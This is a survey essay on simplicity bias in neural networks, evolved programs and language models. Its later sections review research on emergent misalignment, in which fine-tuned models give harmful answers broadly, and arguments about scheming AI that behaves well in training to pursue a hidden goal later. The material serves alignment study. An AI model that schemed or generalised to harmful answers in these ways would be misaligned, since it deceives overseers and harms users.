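Regular networks need not be modular. A modular network has groups of neurons with many connections within each group and few between groups, and the groups may all be different. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved directly encoded networks that took eight pixels as input, to detect whether the left and right halves both contained a certain kind of object. They selected some populations for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and a low total connection cost. Only the populations selected for low connection cost produced strongly modular networks, many of which processed the two halves separately. These networks also solved the task more reliably and adapted faster when it changed.

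The two treatments differed only in the connection cost, so that cost caused the modularity. The task suited modular networks because the two halves of the picture can be processed separately. A year later, Joost Huizinga, Mouret and Clune added the same cost to HyperNEAT and obtained networks that were both modular and regular. HyperNEAT alone had produced regularity without much modularity, so regularity and modularity can need separate biases.

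### One picture, two kinds of network

On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolved pictures drawn by CPPNs. They saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. They could also continue evolving a picture that someone else had published. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to draw three of the Picbreeder pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple).

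They first rewrote each evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, adding units that pass a value on unchanged wherever a connection skipped a layer. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network on all 256 × 256 pixels until its picture was nearly identical to the original. They call this training conventional SGD, although each step used the whole picture.

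Each hidden unit has an output for every pixel, so the researchers could also draw its behaviour as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most units showed irregular, rapidly varying patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

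The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, changing a weight could open the skull's mouth or swing the apple's stem. In the trained networks, this usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe such a network as fractured, because it handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other.

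A simple picture can come from an irregular network because the training error depends only on the output. Suppose the target is symmetric. One network could compute a Gaussian of *x* first and derive everything else from it, so any later change affects both sides equally. Another could compute the left and right halves with separate units and add the results. Both networks produce the same picture, but changing one weight in the second may alter only one side. The experiment is therefore consistent with the evidence that networks favour simple functions, but it shows that this preference does not ensure that networks compute those functions economically.

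Kumar and colleagues also distinguish good organisation from compression. The shortest network that draws a skull might have no weight that can be changed to open the mouth, because drawing one fixed skull doesn't require one.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was well organised but spread each feature over many units. They redrew the skull network's activity along its main directions of variation, which made it look only slightly more orderly. Changing weights in random directions still broke up the trained network's picture but gave meaningful variations of the evolved network's picture. The result also held for ordinary ReLU networks.

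The choice of pictures is a more serious problem. There were only three, and people had bred them over many generations, probably favouring symmetry. Each picture also came from an evolved network, so a well-organised solution was certain to exist, which may not be true of an arbitrary photograph. Gradient descent also had to match a fixed picture, while Picbreeder's users could follow whatever looked interesting. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later pictures inherited it.

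An earlier experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. According to Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley reported in 2011 that when Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce a given picture, it needed considerably more units and connections than the original network. Nobody has yet isolated the role of human taste, but a version of Picbreeder that Earle and colleagues built in 2026, in which AI agents make the choices, could help to do so.

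The network's wiring matters too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised most of its weights and retrained it. Many units became symmetric, though the network never became as well organised as the original. They also repeatedly removed one unit from each pair that behaved alike and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more regular. Three standard pruning methods did not make the units more regular at the same network size.

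Do and colleagues scored the networks by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Networks from their method scored between 0.05 and 0.28, and those from the standard methods scored 0. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell in shallower and deeper networks. The score is imperfect because a weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes.

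They also argue that the share of solutions with well-organised settings shrinks towards zero as networks become wider, which would explain why training rarely finds them. But for two-layer networks, their upper limit on this share approaches 1 as the width grows, so it does not show that the share shrinks.

When a network learns to draw one picture, training covers every pixel, so these experiments can't show whether a disorganised network predicts unseen cases worse. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of Kumar's co-authors, tested this on grokking in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained a second network to compress the activity of the main network's units to two or four numbers and reconstruct it, and penalised the main network when the reconstruction was poor. On the butterfly, this made the units more symmetric and the picture slightly worse, though not from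 every random starting point.

They then trained a transformer on the division task from the original grokking experiment. With weight decay alone, it typically took 98,000 steps to generalise. Adding the best version of the penalty reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same penalty reduced it from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs never generalised.

This links regular activity to faster generalisation, but regularity may not be the whole cause. In another version, adding a second network with fixed random weights reduced the steps before generalisation from 98,000 to 33,000, and training that network reduced them to 13,000. Much of the benefit came from compressing the activity to two numbers, which requires no learned model of what is regular. The step counts also exclude the training of the second network.

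### Long programs that do simple things

Genetic programming evolves programs directly by running each one to measure its fitness, then mutating and recombining the code (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*). The programs tend to grow longer over generations with little or no improvement in what they do, which programmers call bloat. This is hard to reconcile with any general claim of a bias toward simplicity.

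A tiny programming language shows how this can happen. Each program has one bit of memory, which starts as the input and ends as the output. The four instructions set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or do nothing. The table counts all programs at each of three lengths.

| Instructions | All programs | Always return 0 | Copy the input | Share that ignore the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
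| 5 | 1,024 | 496 | 16 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 523,776 | 512 | 99.9% |

Each behaviour can be produced by far more long programs than short ones. So once a search has found a program that copies its input, any change that preserves this behaviour is more likely to lengthen the program than shorten it. Yet almost all long programs ignore their input, because a single "set" instruction erases the result of everything before it.

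William Langdon and Riccardo Poli found the first of these patterns in much richer languages. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they sampled random programs and showed that beyond a certain length, the proportion with each level of fitness hardly changes. The number of programs at a given level therefore grows exponentially with length. When better programs are hard to find, selection keeps those that are as good as their parents, and most of these are longer. A rival explanation for this growth is that useless code protects a program, because a random change is then less likely to hit a part that matters. Both may be true.

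Langdon also analysed loop-free programs on simple machines and concluded that most long random programs compute constants and most of the rest compute simple functions. Instructions destroy information when they overwrite memory, much as layers of random logical functions do when they merge their inputs.

A search can favour long code and simple behaviour at the same time. In algorithmic probability, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. In a search that gives equal weight to all programs up to some length, long programs dominate because there are more of them. Bloat is evidence against the claim that evolution finds short descriptions unaided, but not against a bias towards simple functions. Engineers who want short programs usually have to limit or penalise length, just as Clune, Mouret and Lipson had to penalise connections.

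### Program search with language models

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) uses a language model to mutate programs. The model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, which a separate evaluator runs and scores. The programs construct mathematical objects, so they act as an indirect encoding of them.

One of FunSearch's tasks was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three possible values per coordinate, there are 3^8 = 6,561 points to choose from. FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, suggest that searching for programs favours objects with short descriptions, and that this helps when good solutions are highly structured.

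On a related problem, the researchers read a successful program and noticed that it treated coordinates in groups of three, which revealed an unexpected symmetry. They then restricted the search to objects with this symmetry and found better ones in higher dimensions. This is good evidence that the symmetry was useful for that problem, but it doesn't show that FunSearch is biased toward symmetric objects over equally good asymmetric ones, because the researchers imposed the restriction themselves.

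AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can change whole files of code. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method. It often evolves a program that searches for an object numerically, and a short program of this kind can produce an object with no visible structure. Later in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. For some problems, they scored each program on many sizes of the same problem, which rewards a general rule over a list of stored answers.

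In the experiments published with AlphaEvolve, removing any one of several components, such as the evolutionary loop or the larger language model, made the results worse, but none of the experiments varied the length of the programs or the symmetry of the objects. A test like the one Clune and colleagues ran on HyperNEAT would search for the same objects directly and through programs, with the same computing budget, on problems whose best solutions range from regular to irregular. It would also have to separate the effect of the encoding from that of the language model, which learned from code and mathematics written by people, who tend to prefer short programs and symmetric constructions.

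## Evidence from large language models

A bias in a language model may reflect the preferences of the people who wrote its training text, so its source is harder to identify than in a small network. Researchers also can't list every function a large model might have learned, or train it a thousand times from new random weights. Instead, they examine the probabilities it assigns to sequences, how it uses examples in its prompt, and how further training changes it.

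### Probabilities of number sequences

In 2023, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on sequences of whole numbers. Each sequence came from a formula that combined the number 2 and the position *i* by addition, multiplication or integer division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The researchers listed all small formulas and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. On average, the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

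This bias could come from the training data, because sequences such as the even numbers and the squares are common in text. In a comparison using GPT-2, however, untrained copies already favoured strings that repeat a short block, in line with other results on random transformers, and trained copies favoured them more strongly. The architecture therefore produced part of the bias, and training on structured text added to it.

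### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) argues that ordinary training rewards models for doing this in a way that encodes the examples in few bits. Training minimises the sum of log₂(1/*q*) over a sequence, where *q* is the probability the model gave each item before seeing it. This sum is also the number of bits needed to send the sequence with a code that updates after every item.

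Suppose the items are labels that follow a rule. A learner that gives each of the first three labels a probability of one half, then predicts the rest correctly with certainty, has a total loss of 3 bits. If it needs 20 examples to find the rule, the loss is 20 bits. Training over many tasks therefore favours models that find rules from few examples. In this account, a rule is simple if the learner finds it quickly. Simplicity then depends on the learner's previous tasks, so it need not match program length in an ordinary programming language.

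To test the theory, Elmoznino and colleagues trained transformers in two ways. One group predicted the label of a new example, as in ordinary training. The other predicted the label of an example already in the prompt, which rewards fitting the data but not generalising from it. A narrow bottleneck in the network prevented the second group from looking up the answer. With short prompts, the first group did better on new examples, especially on harder tasks. With long prompts, the two groups did equally well. When both fitted polynomials to 15 noisy points, the second group used unnecessary high powers, while the first stayed closer to the true curve.

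The training objective doesn't guarantee success on an unfamiliar task. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples from the game Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden code from feedback on guesses. GPT-4 predicted the feedback on new guesses much less well than a small transformer trained on the game. It even did worse than a baseline that only counted how often each kind of feedback had appeared in the prompt.

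### Training on simple and complex tasks

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a transformer picks the simpler of two explanations that both fit its prompt. It uses Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols, one in an order-1 chain and three in an order-3 chain. An order-3 chain can imitate any order-1 chain by ignoring all but the last symbol.

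The researchers trained a transformer on an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains, with new random chains each time. The trained model's predictions matched the statistics of pairs of symbols when it was given a sequence from an order-1 chain, and the statistics of four symbols in a row when the sequence came from an order-3 chain.

Bayes' rule explains this without any built-in preference for order 1. For a sequence of *T* symbols from an alphabet of *V*, the logarithm of the probability that a random order-*s* chain produces it is approximately

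(fit to the data) − ½ × *V*^*s*(*V* − 1) × ln *T*

The factor *V*^*s*(*V* − 1) is the number of probabilities that one can set freely. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 and an order-3 chain has 54. If the sequence came from an order-1 chain, both orders fit it about equally well, so the smaller penalty favours order 1. If it came from an order-3 chain, the advantage in fit of order 3 grows in proportion to *T* and eventually outweighs the penalty, which grows only with ln *T*.

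The most informative result came from a transformer trained only on order-3 chains, which kept using order-3 statistics when given an order-1 sequence. The same thing happened in a linear regression version of the experiment. In these tests, the preference for the simpler explanation came from a training mixture that included simple tasks, not from the architecture alone.

Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted both of two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits". On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. These results are consistent with a preference for simplicity, but the simple rule always used the first bit, which may stand out for reasons other than simplicity.

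### Stating the most economical explanation

A model may favor simplicity in its predictions without being able to state the simplest hypothesis. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models could state it, using puzzles about invented categories. Each puzzle described a tree of categories with some facts missing, and the model had to supply hypotheses that explained a list of observations. For example, suppose rats and squirrels are rodents, and the observations show that both are mammals. The single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains both observations, so it is simpler than the pair "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals."

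With one missing fact and a tree of height 1, all the models found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts, accuracy at height 2 was below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. At height 4, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of the puzzles, but rarely in the simplest way. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, was better than most, but it also found valid explanations more often than the simplest ones.

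One common error was to repeat an observation as a hypothesis, which is equivalent to memorising a training example. Fine-tuning a small model on such puzzles raised its score by 11 percentage points at height 1 but only 1.5 at height 4. These results don't contradict the findings about prediction, because they come from counting hypotheses in a written answer, while those findings concern the probability of a sequence.

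### Models that learn from earlier models

A weak preference can have a large effect if each learner's output becomes the next learner's training data, because each learner sees only a limited sample and fills the gaps according to its own bias. Researchers call this process iterated learning and use it to model how languages change. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that if the learners are Bayesian, share a prior and choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior probability, the probability of a learner choosing each hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

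*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a 2021 simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of ten small networks each passed on the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". A quantifier is monotone if adding objects of the right kind can never make a statement containing it false, or can never make one true. "At least three" is monotone, but "an even number of" isn't. The quantifiers started with random meanings and became almost perfectly monotone under many settings. Earlier experiments had found that single networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily, so passing the meanings from generation to generation amplified a known bias.

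Large language models can also make an invented language more regular. *Searching for Structure* (2024) started chains of models with random words for groups of coloured shapes. In one of the resulting languages, every word for a group of three ends in "pitite". This may happen partly because networks learn structured mappings faster than arbitrary ones, as Ren (2025) found in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.

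With ordinary text, the effect can reverse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes chains of ten generations run with two models of 7 billion weights. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so changes passed to the next generation only through the text. Word forms became more regular in English, German and Turkish. For English, the researchers also scored how closely similarity of meaning went with similarity of grammatical form. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

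The structure was preserved when Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages whose content a reader could best recover in tests, but not when they kept a random 70%. They conclude that a preference for compressible language produces useful structure only when the language also has to communicate something. To check that the early rise was not just due to the removal of irregularities, they repeated the experiment with artificially regular starting text. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but an increase of 0.02 is weak evidence of an early rise.

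These chains show which patterns a pretrained model favours, but not how much of that preference comes from its architecture and how much from the human text it was trained on.

### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. It also reports that training a single rank-1 adapter, a small set of added weights that responds to one direction of a layer's input, can produce the effect.

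Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, asked why models learn general misalignment when the training examples require only a narrow behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with fewer bad examples it learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well.

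The researchers obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty grew as the model's output probabilities on questions about other subjects moved away from those of the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. If the penalty was too weak, a model could look narrow but become generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the added weights. They therefore used only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

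They compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of added weights: a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter, and a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to one layer's activity.

| Measurement | Narrow solution | General solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the medical examples, at the best scale | higher | lower |
| Norm of the added weights at that scale | usually larger | usually smaller |
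| Loss after random changes to those weights | rises faster | rises more slowly |
| KL divergence from the original model | about half as large | about twice as large |

They also continued training the narrow solutions without the penalty. Both the steering vectors and the adapters turned into general solutions.

### Was the general solution simpler?

Soligo and colleagues call the general solution more "efficient", meaning that it reaches a low loss with a small norm, and more "stable". The norm is calculated from the weights, independently of the model's answers. It is most meaningful for the steering vector, which has no second layer of weights that could be rescaled to compensate. The general solution is usually simpler by this measure, but it changes the model's outputs more than the other solution does.

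A more basic problem is that the general solution has lower loss, so gradient descent would favour it even without a bias towards simplicity. The penalty may have raised the narrow solution's loss, but training did not find a better narrow solution when the researchers removed the penalty.

In the discussion of the post, several people suggested why a general rule might fit medical examples better than a narrow one. To follow a narrow rule, a model has to identify which questions are medical, and mistakes can add a lot to the loss. Suppose a model following the general rule always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95, for an average loss of 0.05. If a model following the narrow rule does the same for 99 medical questions in 100, but misclassifies the other one and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001, its average loss is 0.12. On this explanation, the extra condition makes the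 narrow rule both more complicated and less accurate. Nobody had tested the explanation at that point.

The explanation also assumes that "give bad answers" is already a simple rule for the model. That may be true after pretraining on stories and arguments in which different kinds of bad behaviour appear together. A network without this pretraining might need a separate rule for each subject. So the general solution, if it is simpler, is simpler relative to what the model has already learned. Soligo and colleagues leave open why pretraining produces such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment.

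### Rival explanations

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to look for solutions other than the general one. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with the finding that the general solution is easy to reach, although the runs may all have ended in the same region of weight space.

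They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment than those with the most upvotes, but both caused some. A model can't learn a rule such as "give bad advice" from good answers, so part of the effect may come from the model losing some of its earlier safety training.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the models learn one general rule. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity before fine-tuning and its average activity for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to this average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This resembles the behaviour of very wide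 networks, in which correcting the output for one input also changes the outputs for similar inputs.

The format of the data mattered too. Rewriting advice as computer code, or otherwise changing its format while keeping the content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The direction of internal activity associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but the direction in models trained on insecure code was unrelated to these. In one test, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

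These results count against a single rule that applies equally everywhere, but training could still change a model's answers to many similar prompts more easily than its answers to medical prompts alone. Some findings may also depend on details of the experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment changes substantially with the model that judges the answers, and the reason for the broad generalisation remains contested.

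### Counting arguments about goals

Some arguments about scheming, or deceptive alignment, in future AI systems apply simplicity bias to goals instead of functions. A scheming system has an unintended goal and behaves well during training because it expects this to serve that goal later. Evan Hubinger, in a 2022 talk, and Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 report, discussed two reasons training might produce such systems.

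- **Simplicity.** A system that pursues the intended goal must represent that goal accurately, which may take many bits. A schemer could have a very simple long-term goal and work out how to behave in training from its general knowledge.
- **Number.** Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well in training, but few goals match the intended one. More possible schemers than aligned systems would therefore perform well.

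Carlsmith distinguished a strict version of the second argument, in which every possible goal is equally likely, from a "hazy" version, to which he gave more weight. The hazy version's only premises are that schemers are among the many systems that would do well in training, and that nobody knows enough about training to dismiss them.

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks often do well. They also doubt that a network has a goal separate from its behaviour. If it doesn't, there is nothing definite to count.

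Counting arguments treat the larger group as more likely, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* says is justified only if there is no strong reason to expect the smaller one. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein among so many possible ones. Evidence from RNA illustrates the weakness of this reasoning, since the shapes found in nature are among the few that random sequences often produce.

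Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways to implement each function. Simple functions have more of them, so this count predicts that networks generalise. The sampling experiments support this for small networks. But the same correction applies to the argument that training is likely to produce schemers because they could have many different goals. For that argument to work, schemers' implementations would also have to fill more of the weight space than those of aligned systems, or be easier for gradient descent to reach, and nobody has estimated either.

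Other critics replied that networks generalise only because researchers spent years finding methods that work, and that no such methods exist for preventing scheming. Tanh networks with large initial weights give this some support, since they fit their data but predict poorly. But the network of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues predicted almost as well without two standard aids to generalisation as with them. Neither result settles how training affects a model's goals.

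### Can anyone measure the simplicity of a goal?

The simplicity argument first requires that a schemer's goal be simpler than the intended one, but no one has a way to measure the complexity of a goal inside a network. Lempel-Ziv complexity and sensitivity apply to outputs, and a schemer could give the same outputs as an aligned system throughout training. Program length depends on the language, and for a pretrained model the relevant language includes the concepts it has learned from text. If "behave badly" is a simple concept for such a model, "be helpful" may be simple too. One commenter on the work of Soligo and colleagues suggested that emergent misalignment is broad for the same reason that training models to be helpful succeeds.

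The size of a simpler goal's advantage depends on how quickly probability falls with description length. If probability halves with each extra bit, a goal that is 10 bits shorter makes a system about 1,000 times as probable, other things being equal. With the flatter prior estimated for tanh networks with large initial weights, the factor is only about 90. Both rates describe functions of seven inputs, and nobody has measured the corresponding rate for goals in a language model.

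The comparison has to cover the whole system, so other things may not be equal. A schemer has to recognise training and work out which behaviour will serve its goal. It may do much of this with abilities that the system needs anyway, but the extra reasoning takes computation on every task. Hubinger accepted that a bias towards fast computation would count against schemers. Gradient descent also favours functions that it can build in small steps, so a system with a short description might still be hard to reach.

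Experiments have shown that a network can learn an unintended goal that is easier than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. This shortcut involves no deception. The researchers could detect it by moving the coin, and they made it less common by including some training levels with the coin elsewhere.

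Soligo and colleagues' comparison of narrow and general misalignment comes closest to the measurement needed to test the simplicity argument. They built two solutions to the same task and compared their loss, norm and stability. To do the same for scheming, researchers would need a schemer and an aligned system with the same architecture and equally good behaviour in training. They would also need a way to tell the two apart without relying on that behaviour.
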